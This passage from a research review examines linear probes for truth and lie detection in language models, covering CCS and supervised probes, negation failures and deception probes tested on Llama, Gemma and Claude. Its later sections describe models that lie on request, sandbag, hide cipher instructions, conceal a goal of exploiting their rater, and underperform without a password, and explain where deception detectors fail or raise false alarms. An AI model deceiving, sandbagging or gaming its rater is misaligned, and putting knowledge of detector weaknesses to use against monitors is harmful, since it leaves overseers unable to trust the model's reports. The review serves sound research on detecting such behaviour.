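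Marks pointed out that real probes do much better than this. In his experiment, a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, although probes transferred less well from ordinary statements to negated ones. So either most of these XORs do not exist or something reduces their influence.

Differences in salience could be the reason. Suppose the truth feature has size 1 in the activations and the XOR has size s. A probe that uses the difference between the average true and the average false activation gives the two features weights in proportion to their sizes, 1 and −s. Each feature then contributes its weight times its size, so the score is

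a − s²·a·b

which equals (1 + s²)a on the training topic and (1 − s²)a on the new one. If the XOR is half as large as the truth feature, the score changes from 1.25a to 0.75a. Every answer stays correct, with a smaller margin. Once the activations contain noise, a smaller margin means more errors, so the XOR still does some harm. Shah had made the same point in words, and expected basic features to be more salient than XORs.

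Marks's data were consistent with this. The directions for "not" and "Alice" ranked first and third by variance, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction onwards. CCS is more vulnerable to XORs than other probes because its normalisation deliberately removes one basic feature, the answer word, so XORs containing that word have one less feature to compete with. Shah expected that without normalisation, CCS would have learned to detect the answer word itself in most of the DeepMind experiments.

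The number of XORs was another worry. If a model represented every XOR of its features, including XORs of three or more, ten features would produce another 1,013 (2¹⁰ − 1 − 10). Anyone collecting the truth-like directions to choose among them would have a far longer list. But a model cannot represent every XOR of all its features. One commenter on Marks's test gave a proof that making every XOR of N features linearly readable takes a number of dimensions that grows exponentially, roughly as 2^(N/2). A model with 5,120 dimensions could do this for about 24 features at most. Shah thought that XORs of two features would be common and that those of more features would quickly become too faint or too useless to matter. In that case, ten features would add about 45 XORs.

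### Where the XORs may come from

Marks thought XORs were most likely a by-product of other computations. Other commenters suggested that a model might compute many combinations in its early layers because any of them could be needed later, or that features interfere with each other when many of them share the same neurons.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, worked out a version of the by-product explanation in a toy model. The network received 100 yes/no inputs, only three of them on at a time, and had to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only when both inputs are on. There are 4,950 pairs, but the network had only 1,000 neurons, too few for each pair to have its own.

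In the solution that training found, every neuron responds to every input. Its weight for each input is either slightly positive, about 0.1, or more strongly negative, about −0.25, with no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons thus fall into four groups. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a small constant, here 0.05, and outputs 0 if the sum is negative. Ignoring the other inputs, the groups respond as follows:

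| First and second input | A: both weights positive | B1: only first positive | B2: only second positive | C: both negative | XOR = (20/3)·(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AND that the network was meant to compute is 4·(A + C − B1 − B2). The four columns differ enough that other weighted sums of them give every other yes/no function of the two inputs, including the XOR in the last column. A linear probe could therefore read an XOR from the network even though the network's task didn't require one.

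The toy model also gives a possible reason that probes transfer at all. Reading the XOR takes weights of up to 13.3, while reading a single input takes weights of at most 4. Researchers usually penalise large weights when training a probe, so training tends to produce a probe that reads the single input, even if both fit the training data equally well. Newgas noted that one common type of penalty can reverse this tendency.

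It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because the inputs were artificial and independent of each other, and the network had a single layer of neurons. Much the same pattern also appeared when the first layer kept its random starting weights, which suggests that a large enough random network could make XORs readable too, yet they were not readable in Marks's shuffled LLaMA. The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks differ in many ways, but the toy model does not explain why training made XORs readable in LLaMA.

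### From planted features to ordinary data

Farquhar and colleagues admitted that nobody looking for deception would add random words to the texts. They worried that ordinary data may contain unnoticed distractors. For example, the questions in a dataset might happen to begin with either "What" or "Why". Or the researchers might be confused about what they are looking for, and that confusion might affect how they word their questions.

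The planted features show that such a distractor would be enough to mislead these methods. A low CCS loss and clearly separated clusters don't rule out the problem, since the probes for "Banana" had both. The DeepMind researchers recommended tests of this kind as sanity checks for new methods. Because the distractor is planted, the experimenter knows exactly what it is and can measure how often a probe tracks it.

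These experiments don't show how common strong distractors are in ordinary data. The planted features were unusually strong because each was completely consistent and divided the questions into equal halves, which maximises its variance. If only 10% of the questions began with "Why", the XOR of this feature with the answer word would have 36% of the variance of an evenly divided one, and the correct answer could more easily outweigh it. Shah remarked that a distractor has to be clean, or PCA may pick up other sources of variance. In the same experiments, all three methods found the sentiment of the film reviews when the default prompts were used with no planted feature, which is evidence against strong distractors being common.

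Marks also raised a less reassuring explanation for that success. If models represent XORs of simple word features, one of them could be the XOR of "the review contains 'great'" and "the answer is 'positive'". A review containing "great" is usually positive, so this feature largely separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A few similar features for other words could give a probe high accuracy on film reviews even if the model never represented whether the completed text was true. Marks had long doubted that the small models in the CCS paper understood their prompts, and thought that such features might explain why CCS worked on them anyway.

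Planted words such as "Banana" and Alice's stated opinions were independent of the correct answer, so the accuracy of a probe that followed them dropped to 50%, which anyone with labels would notice. A distractor that agrees with the correct answer on nearly all the test questions would not show up this way, because accuracy would stay high. Human opinion is the most worrying example, for the reasons Levinstein and Herrmann gave. Alice's bias against companies comes closest to imitating such a distractor, because she is right about every other topic, but the researchers could detect it only because they knew which topic she would get wrong.

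## Negation tests of probes trained with and without labels

A distractor that agrees with the correct answer on nearly every test question is hard to notice, but researchers can expose some distractors by changing the sentences. One of the simplest changes is to insert the word "not", which reverses the truth of a sentence and leaves almost all of its other words in place. A probe that tracks truth should then reverse its answer. Levinstein and Herrmann ran this test on probes trained with labels and probes trained without them. Their preprint appeared in June 2023, and *Philosophical Studies* later published a revised version.

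### The supervised probe

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA-30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They kept the classifier's design and, like Azaria and Mitchell, tested it on a topic left out of training. Azaria and Mitchell shared their code and datasets, including 10,000 additional sentences about capital cities. The probes read layers 52, 56 and 60, and Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten probes for each topic and layer.

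On ordinary sentences, the method worked about as well as originally claimed. Accuracy was 69 to 79% on chemical elements, about 73% on animals, 87 to 88% on cities and 97% on capitals, though the capitals dataset overlaps with the one on cities.

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the scientific facts and company statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained one set of probes only on ordinary sentences from the other topics. They trained a second set on those sentences plus the ordinary versions of the test sentences and negated sentences from the other negated topic. The table gives accuracy in percent. About half of the negated sentences are true, so guessing scores about 50%.

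| Test sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, with negated company statements in training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Company statements | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated company statements | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated company statements, with negated facts in training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

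Probes trained without negations did worse than guessing in five of six cases. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negated sentence the same answer as the original, so with 82% accuracy on the facts, it would score about 18% on their negations. The probes actually scored 37 to 41%, so the word did change some of their answers, but too few or the wrong ones.

Azaria and Mitchell had checked that their classifier did more than memorise its training sentences. On OPT-6.7b, its accuracy on the training data averaged 86.4% with the real labels and 62.5% with shuffled labels, so they concluded that it must exploit some structure in the data. The negation results are compatible with this but suggest that the structure was something other than truth.

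A probe might register how probable a text is instead of whether it is true. In Marks and Tegmark's later datasets for *The Geometry of Truth*, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement about a city's location correlates with the statement's truth at 0.85. For the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. A probe that registered only probability would therefore do well on the ordinary sentences and score below 50% on the negated ones.

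The results for the second set of probes are harder to interpret. Levinstein and Herrmann found them surprisingly poor given the extra training data, but the 550 negated company statements made up only about 3% of the sentences used to train the probes for negated facts. Training on the ordinary versions of the test sentences may also have done harm, because a probe trained to label "The earth orbits the sun" as true might give the same label to a sentence that differs by one word.

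The choice of layers may also have lowered the scores. Levinstein and Herrmann used only the last nine layers, whereas Azaria and Mitchell's probe on Llama 2-7b did best in the middle layer. But later researchers found the same failure in the middle layers of other models when they trained probes on ordinary sentences alone, so the use of late layers cannot fully explain it.

### CCS on a sentence and its negation

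For CCS, Levinstein and Herrmann used the same facts and company statements and paired each sentence with its negation. Burns and colleagues had mostly built their pairs from longer texts, such as film reviews followed by an answer. The plain sentences are closer to the examples Burns and colleagues used to explain the method, and they directly test whether a probe is consistent under negation.

The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57%. Accuracy can't fall below 50% because of how the sign is chosen. Levinstein and Herrmann gave detailed figures for a probe with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The last two columns show its average output for each kind of sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

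| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Ordinary sentences | Negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

These losses are far below the constant probe's 0.20, so all three probes were excellent by the method's own measure. About half of the sentences of each kind are true, so a probe that tracked truth would average about 0.5 in both of the last columns. The probes in layers 56 and 60 had learned to detect negation instead, and classified nearly every ordinary sentence as true and nearly every negated one as false. The layer 52 probe had learned some other feature that was no more useful.

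The probe still distinguished the two kinds of sentence, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the activations as Burns and colleagues did, which should have prevented that.

### Was the hidden layer to blame?

A defender of CCS can object that Burns and colleagues used linear probes, and that normalisation hides much less from a probe with a hidden layer. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second is +1 if the things named in the sentence belong together, like Paris and France, and −1 if they don't. An ordinary sentence such as "Paris is in France" is true exactly when the things it names belong together, so ordinary sentences lie at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Negation reverses this relationship, so negated sentences lie at (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

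If half of the ordinary sentences and half of the negated ones are true, both numbers, x and y, average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so normalisation changes nothing. No linear probe can separate the two groups, because "not" is the XOR of x and y, but a probe with a hidden layer can. One neuron computes max(0, x + y) and another computes max(0, −x − y). Their outputs add up to 2 for every ordinary sentence and 0 for every negated one. From that sum, the probe can output nearly 1 for one sentence in each pair and nearly 0 for the other, which gives almost no loss and 50% accuracy.

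In the journal version, Levinstein and Herrmann accepted the technical point. They restricted the claim about detecting negation to probes with hidden layers, and credited Daniel Filan with pointing out that their linear probes could not separate the two kinds of sentences after normalisation. The objection corrects the explanation of why the probes failed, but the linear probes were no better at finding truth, with losses between 0.002 and 0.004 and accuracies between 53 and 56%.

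The linear probes may have had such a low loss because they overfit, since the two datasets provide fewer than 1,200 pairs and each LLaMA-30b activation has 6,656 dimensions.

Two features of the set-up leave it unclear how far the result extends. In the original experiments, the two halves of a pair usually ended in different answers, and CCS read the activation at the answer. Here both halves end in the same word and differ only earlier in the sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann also read the activation at the last word rather than the full stop, though this made little difference in their preliminary tests. The experiment does show that CCS can fail on about the simplest possible contrast pairs in a model that generates text from left to right. Its accuracy had already been low on GPT-J, the only model of that type in the original paper.

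### What Azaria and Mitchell changed

Levinstein and Herrmann thanked Azaria, who trained the supervised probe with Mitchell, for comments, and thanked both of them for the code and data. But the version of the paper that Azaria and Mitchell published in December 2023, about five months after the critique, doesn't cite it and contains no test on a set of negated sentences. Its limitations section discusses statements about which a model is unsure, languages other than English, and longer responses that contain both true and false sentences, but it doesn't mention negation.

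Azaria and Mitchell's wording became more confident between their April 2023 abstract and the published one. In the first, they hypothesised that a model's internal state can reveal whether a statement is true. In the second, they say that they "provide evidence" for this, and they add the probe's average accuracies. They also argue that the probe is more reliable than the probability a model assigns to a sentence, because that probability depends on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. This is relevant to one rival explanation of the probe's success, but the probability of a whole sentence can be a poor guide to truth even if the probe relies on something closely related, such as how strongly a company is associated with a country.

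The probe could still be useful for its stated purpose of flagging false sentences written by a model, since most of them contain no "not". The negation results are a bigger problem for the argument about belief. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that testing on a new topic forces the probe to extract what the model internally believes. But a feature such as association also carries over from cities to companies, so success on new topics doesn't show that the probe detects belief rather than association.

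### Cleaner sentences and interventions

Marks and Tegmark started from this criticism in *The Geometry of Truth*. They suspected that confusing or ambiguous sentences had obscured the earlier results, so they wrote simple statements that the models would very likely understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Each dataset follows a single template. Some consist of negations, and others join two statements with "and" or "or". Another dataset contains text that is neither true nor false but ends in a probable or an improbable word, to check whether a probe had only learned to recognise probable text.

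They first looked for where LLaMA-2 models store the relevant information. They gave the model two statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a third for it to label, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They also ran the model on the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved the activations. Then they returned to the Chicago text and replaced its activations with the saved ones, one token and one layer at a time (a technique called patching), and measured how much each replacement moved the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

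Three groups of activations had a large effect: one at the name of the city, one at the end of the statement (on its last word and the full stop), and one at the end of the text, where the model produces its answer. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the group at the end of the statement represents whether the statement is true, because it comes after the whole statement and affects the label, so they trained their probes there. They preferred the full stop because the largest differences on the last word sometimes only reflected which word it was. For example, all statements ending in "China" formed one cluster.

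Within each simple dataset, true and false statements separated clearly along the directions of greatest variance in the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, but the direction often differed between datasets. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in earlier layers, roughly orthogonal in one layer, and aligned in later layers. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements also varied with model size, from opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model to the same in the 70-billion-parameter model.

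Marks and Tegmark explained this with two features, one that correlates with truth in both datasets and one whose correlation with truth is positive in one dataset and negative in the other. For cities, the second feature might be close association, since "Beijing" and "China" are as closely associated in "Beijing is not in China" as in "Beijing is in China". If this feature varies more strongly than truth, the directions found in the two datasets will be opposite. Training on ordinary and negated statements together would fix this, because association would no longer predict the label.

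That remedy worked, according to the summary in *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024). Linear probes trained on both ordinary and negated statements about one topic generalised to other topics and to unfamiliar types of statements, while probes trained only on ordinary statements failed on negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark also changed a model's activations along a probe's direction, and could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads, which high accuracy alone cannot show. The result shows that the direction affects how the model judges a statement, but not that the model relies on it whenever it writes text.

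The interventions worked best with a mass-mean probe, whose direction is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. The usual method, logistic regression, can find a direction that classifies well but also contains other features. Suppose that truth adds or subtracts (1, 0), and that an unrelated feature adds or subtracts (0.6, 0.8) equally often for true and false statements. The difference between the averages points along (1, 0). Logistic regression moves towards (0.8, −0.6), because the unrelated feature's projection onto that direction is zero (0.8 · 0.6 − 0.6 · 0.8 = 0). But adding (0.8, −0.6) to an activation adds 1.25 times the truth vector and subtracts 0.75 times the other one, so an intervention along that direction changes both features.

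### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger and colleagues turned the two-feature explanation into an equation and fitted it to data. They approximated the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The vector t_P points from false to true for ordinary statements and from true to false for negated ones. The product τ·p is the same for a statement and its negation, since both factors change sign. It records whether the statement would be true without the "not", and is thus an XOR of truth and negation.

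For example, let μ be zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.2). A probe trained only on ordinary statements, using the difference between the averages, has the direction (1, 1.2). The table compares its scores for four statements with their scores along t_G.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Probe trained on ordinary statements | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earth orbits the sun | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.2) | 2.44 | 1 |
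| The sun orbits the earth | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1.2) | −2.44 | −1 |
| The sun doesn't orbit the earth | +1 | −1 | (1, −1.2) | −0.44 | 1 |
| The earth doesn't orbit the sun | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1.2) | 0.44 | −1 |

The probe gets both ordinary statements right by a wide margin and both negated ones wrong by a narrow margin. If the activations contained noise, some of the wrong answers would become right by chance, and the probe's accuracy on negations would be between 0 and 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann's first set of probes mostly scored in that range, but their classifier was nonlinear, so this example can only suggest why.

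The example also explains the changing angles that Marks and Tegmark saw. If t_G has length 1 and t_P has length s, ordinary statements separate along (1, s) and negated ones along (1, −s). The cosine similarity of these directions is (1 − s²)/(1 + s²). This is −0.8 for s = 3, which makes them nearly opposite, 0 for s = 1 and 0.8 for s = 1/3. A model in which t_G grows relative to t_P from layer to layer would show all three patterns in turn.

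It also suggests why adding a few negated statements to the training data helps so little. If a share q of the training statements are negations, the difference between the averages points along t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P. With the 3% in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment on facts, the score of the true negated statement rises only from −0.44 to about −0.35. It becomes positive once negations make up about 15% of the data, and when they make up half, the t_P term is zero. Training a network can make better use of rare examples than taking a difference between averages, which may be why the accuracy on negated facts still rose above 50%.

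Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions by least squares, using equal numbers of statements from each dataset. Four of their six topics came from Azaria and Mitchell's data, including the facts that Levinstein and Herrmann had negated. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. When they tested on each topic after leaving it out of training, the AUROC of t_G stayed close to 1. The AUROC of t_P was close to 1 on ordinary statements but close to 0 on negated ones, meaning that t_P almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones.

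They reported that their full classifier was 94% accurate, both at distinguishing true from false factual statements and at detecting lies that a model itself had generated. The general direction also worked for German translations and for statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. The equation still needed only two directions. Similar directions appeared in Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

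These results answer the negation test directly. They also show that the new method outperformed ordinary logistic regression only on unfamiliar types of statements and on generated lies. The two did about equally well on statements that resembled the training data in form but concerned other topics.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Researchers have been less optimistic about a universal truth direction since 2025. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested common probes on 16 openly available models with three new datasets. They found that the probes did not provide a reliable direction that transfers between settings, and in some settings did worse than asking the model directly.

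They attributed this partly to the assumption that every statement is either true or false to the model. Their own linear probe, sAwMIL, sorts statements into true, false and neither. It combines multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a group of inputs rather than to each one, with conformal prediction, which calibrates how certain a classifier must be before it gives an answer. This probe outperformed the existing ones. Its results also indicated that truth and falsehood are not symmetric, and that "neither" has its own signal rather than lying halfway between them.

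Experiments with only true and false statements could not have shown this. Bürger and colleagues' equation puts true and false statements at equal distances on either side of the topic's average, but this is the case for any two groups of equal size. An asymmetry can appear only when a third group lies off the line between them. This affects how a user should interpret a low score, because a probe trained on only true and false statements also has to score claims about which the model has no information, and nothing in its training determines what that score will be.

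*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* describes models as representing truth and falsehood with directions that together span a subspace, and reports interventions that indicate these directions affect what the models write. It disagrees with Bürger and colleagues mostly about what one direction can do. Both papers found that a single direction learned from a narrow set of statements is inadequate. Bürger and colleagues varied the grammar and language of statements that were all clearly true or false, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added statements that were neither.

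A probe may also depend on how a statement is written, even when its logical form stays the same. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, among other probes, on transformed versions of the statements in several datasets, and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Unfamiliar topics are unlikely to explain this result, because the paper trained the probes on a mix of all topics instead of holding one out. It chose the best layer using the original statements and then read the same layer for the transformed ones, as a user would have to, since nobody can choose a new layer for each new style of writing. It measured how unusual a statement had become mainly by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability.

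### Which form of the criticism still holds

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded from their measurements that the original probes were probably not finding representations of truth. This is still the best interpretation of the supervised probe's results, because a classifier that often gives the same answer when "not" reverses the truth of a sentence is at least partly tracking something else. But the fault was in particular probes and their training data. The model's activations already contained the necessary information, and training on a balanced set of ordinary and negated statements is enough to correct the fault, even for a linear probe.

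Only the objection to how researchers had tested generalisation still holds. Azaria and Mitchell varied the topic of their sentences but kept the form nearly constant, so their accuracies could not reveal a dependence on form. Bürger and colleagues varied the form too, and their direction passed several tests it had not been trained for. That is good evidence about short, unambiguous factual statements, but it doesn't justify the same confidence about claims that are vague, unfamiliar to the model or part of a long conversation. The balanced training sets also depend on someone having noticed that negation causes problems.

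The criticism of CCS has weakened less. Adding negated sentences to the training data cannot fix CCS, because every contrast pair in the test already contained one and, without labels, the method could not detect that it had found the wrong feature.

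## Tests of supervised lie detectors on models that lie

The probes in the negation tests read sentences that people had written, and the researchers scored the answers against the facts. Catching a lying model is a different task, because a false sentence is a lie only if the model that wrote it represents it as false. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, use this definition and require no intent to mislead. If a user asks for a wrong answer about the capital of France and the model replies "Toronto", it has lied in their sense without deceiving anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a paper from Google DeepMind, are concerned with strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to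 achieve some outcome. The definitions come apart in simple cases:

| Case | Statement is false | Model represents it as false | Model aims to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong answer given on request | Yes | Yes | No |
| False denial to hide wrongdoing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True but misleading answer | No | No | Yes |

A classifier that perfectly separated true statements from false ones would flag honest mistakes as well as lies, while a perfect lie detector would ignore the mistakes. A perfect deception detector would also ignore wrong answers given on request, and it would catch true statements meant to mislead, which the other two would miss.

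### Two early detectors

In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed catching a lying model by asking it unrelated questions. The method uses only the model's answers, so it also works on models whose activations are not available. Smith and colleagues note that questioning can only work if lying has a consistent effect that an interrogator can exploit. In people this effect is often stress, although a person can lie without feeling any. Nobody knows whether lying has a consistent effect on language models, and probes also depend on it having one.

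The best-known probe of this kind came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in 2025. They designed it to detect the intention to deceive rather than false statements. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Each example pairs a simple factual statement with two different instructions, such as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The experimenters prefill the model's response with the same words under both instructions, for example "The blue whale is the...". They cut the statement off five tokens before its end, so the included words usually don't show whether the full statement would be true. They then train a linear probe to identify from the model's activations which of the two instructions it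 received. To judge a new response, the probe scores each token and averages the scores.

Since the words are identical, the probe has to use whatever the instruction changed inside the model and can't rely on recognising false sentences. It may be detecting an intention to deceive, but it may also be detecting only the word "deceptive" in the prompt, or the fact that the model is playing a part.

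Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe did very well in its original tests on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, reaching an AUROC above 0.96 on tests quite unlike its training data. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an illegal tip and must then answer its boss's questions about the trade. Another involves sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses. Natarajan and colleagues summarise its failures as spurious correlations and problems with combining the token scores.

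False alarms matter more in practice than an AUROC suggests. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches every deceptive response but also flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 responses, it will flag one deceptive response and about ten honest ones, so about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. For this reason, later tests of such probes often set the threshold so that only 1% of responses in ordinary chat data trigger an alarm.

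### The Apollo probe on other models

Outside researchers have since trained similar probes on other models, with mixed results:

| Researchers | Model | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Role-play in which the model lies | 0.964 |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5 | The same role-play | 0.696 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Ten datasets | 0.689 on average, from 0.374 to 0.984 |

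Wang and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a replication. They used the same two datasets as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and nearly the same settings, but a different model. When they trained and tested on only the last token of each response, the AUROC rose to 0.816. This was the best result from a search over layers and penalty strengths, so it is somewhat optimistic. Asking after each response whether it contained a lie, and reading the activations at the answer, didn't help overall.

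Natarajan and colleagues took their ten datasets from the Apollo paper and from Liars' Bench, a large benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. Liars' Bench varies what the model lies about and why. It includes material from MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues that first asks a model for its view of a fact and then gives it a role with a reason to contradict that view. Gemma wrote its own responses to all the scenarios. The table below compares the probe that used the default instructions with the best of 16 probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained with instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion or lying under pressure.

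| Dataset | Default probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lies the prompt explicitly asks for ("convincing game") | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The default probe did best where the prompt told the model to lie, which is also the situation in its training data. On sandbagging, where the Apollo probe had succeeded with Llama, it was close to chance. On the known facts from MASK, it did worse than chance, usually scoring honest answers higher than lies. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.626, so most of the targeted probe's improvement on that dataset comes from getting the direction right.

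Natarajan and colleagues give an example that may explain the reversal. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. When the model answered truthfully, the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe trained with instructions about overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the default probe reacts when a model departs from what its role requires, which would include answering honestly in a role that calls for lying.

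The default probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, so a developer whose users write a lot of stories would get many false alarms from such a probe. Levy had already examined a related probe in 2024 and concluded that it mainly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Parrack and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that probes trained on paired instructions pick up spurious correlations.

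A probe can fail these tests even when the activations contain the relevant information. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, and its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. As in the experiments with planted distractors, a linear probe could learn the distinction from labels in the right setting, but training in other settings produced a different direction. Probes trained on labelled lies are of little use against a kind of lie that nobody has labelled yet.

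The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, layers, facts and choices of tokens to see which of these affected performance. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the figure for instructions was 71.0%. They took this as a sign that the probes detect the intent behind a response rather than its content. But the instructions are the only thing that differs between the two halves of a training pair, so their wording would affect a probe just as much if it had learned to recognise instructions instead of intent.

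Their advice is to choose a probe for the kind of deception an organisation fears most. The jump from 0.689 to 0.797 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they picked the best targeted probe for each dataset after seeing the results. A single probe, chosen beforehand for its average performance on a separate sample, reached only 0.721. They therefore also generated test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe meant for a given kind beat the default for 12 of the 16, but ranked among the top three probes for only eight. Many of the probes gave similar scores, which suggests that they share a general signal.

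Model size could account for part of the gap between the Apollo results and the later ones, because Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Natarajan and colleagues used the larger model only to study the variation, and did not repeat their full comparison on it. Gemma's responses may also have been less clearly deceptive. Smith and colleagues warn that a scenario designed for one model may produce quite different behaviour in another.

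### Deception without an instruction to deceive

Most of these experiments use training examples from a model told to deceive, while a deployed model would deceive without being told to. Luikham (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. Every prompt contained a scenario, a fact and a question about that fact. The instructed prompts also told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. The spontaneous prompts gave it only an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether the response was honest.

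A probe trained on instructed deception separated the instructed responses perfectly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the instruction was in the prompt and the probe only had to detect its effects. In the spontaneous version, honest and deceptive responses came from the same kind of prompt, and the results depended on the direction of transfer:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
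| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The last row is the situation users of a detector would normally face. An AUROC of 0.918 is far better than guessing and closer to the Apollo results than to those on Gemma. But it is the best value Luikham found after trying different tokens, and performance drops a lot when the probe has to identify the kind of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples recognised 99.5% of the honest responses, but only 16% of the invented answers and 39% of the omissions.

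Luikham offers two explanations for the asymmetry. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that detects them can also detect the more obvious instructed kind. Or the judge's imperfect labels may have kept the probe from relying on details of one setting. On a sample of 120 responses, the judge agreed with a human rater 85% of the time about invention and 82% about omission. The experiment tested only one model, using scenarios written by another, and Luikham does not claim that the scenarios are realistic.

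The study also tested whether the directions affect the model's behavior. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that the evidence for truth probes did not show such an effect. Adding the direction for instructed invention to the activations raised the average invention score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting it turned 97% of the invented answers into honest ones, compared with 35% for random directions, although there were few invented answers. So instructed and spontaneous invention seem to share part of a mechanism.

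The directions that worked best for changing behaviour came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604). The probes worked best on the response. Evidence that one direction controls deception therefore doesn't show that the direction a probe uses to detect deception also controls it.

### Asking the model about its own statements

A probe is worth the trouble only if it beats simpler methods. Wang and colleagues compared many techniques for detecting lies, and allowed none of them to use labelled examples from the test settings, because people will most need a lie detector where they can't check the answers themselves. Labelled data on unrelated topics was allowed. They used Claude models in five settings:

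- In the MASK setting, a role gives the model a reason to contradict something it otherwise states correctly.
- In the harm setting, the user announces a harmful purpose, and the model gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that it answers correctly for other users.
- In the secret-instruction setting, the model has learned to follow instructions in a simple cipher and to deny that they exist.
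- In the auditing setting, the model has learned to exploit flaws in the system that rates its answers, and to hide this goal.
- In the password setting, the model has learned to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contains a password.

The simplest method showed the model a transcript of its own conversation and asked it to rate from 1 to 100 how likely the transcript was to contain a false statement. This method reached an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method in the study reached 0.88. It trained the model on examples of honest answers and confessions unrelated to the test settings, then asked for the same judgement with a prompt calling for complete honesty. Changing the model's activations to make it more honest before asking it gave only 0.54, little better than guessing.

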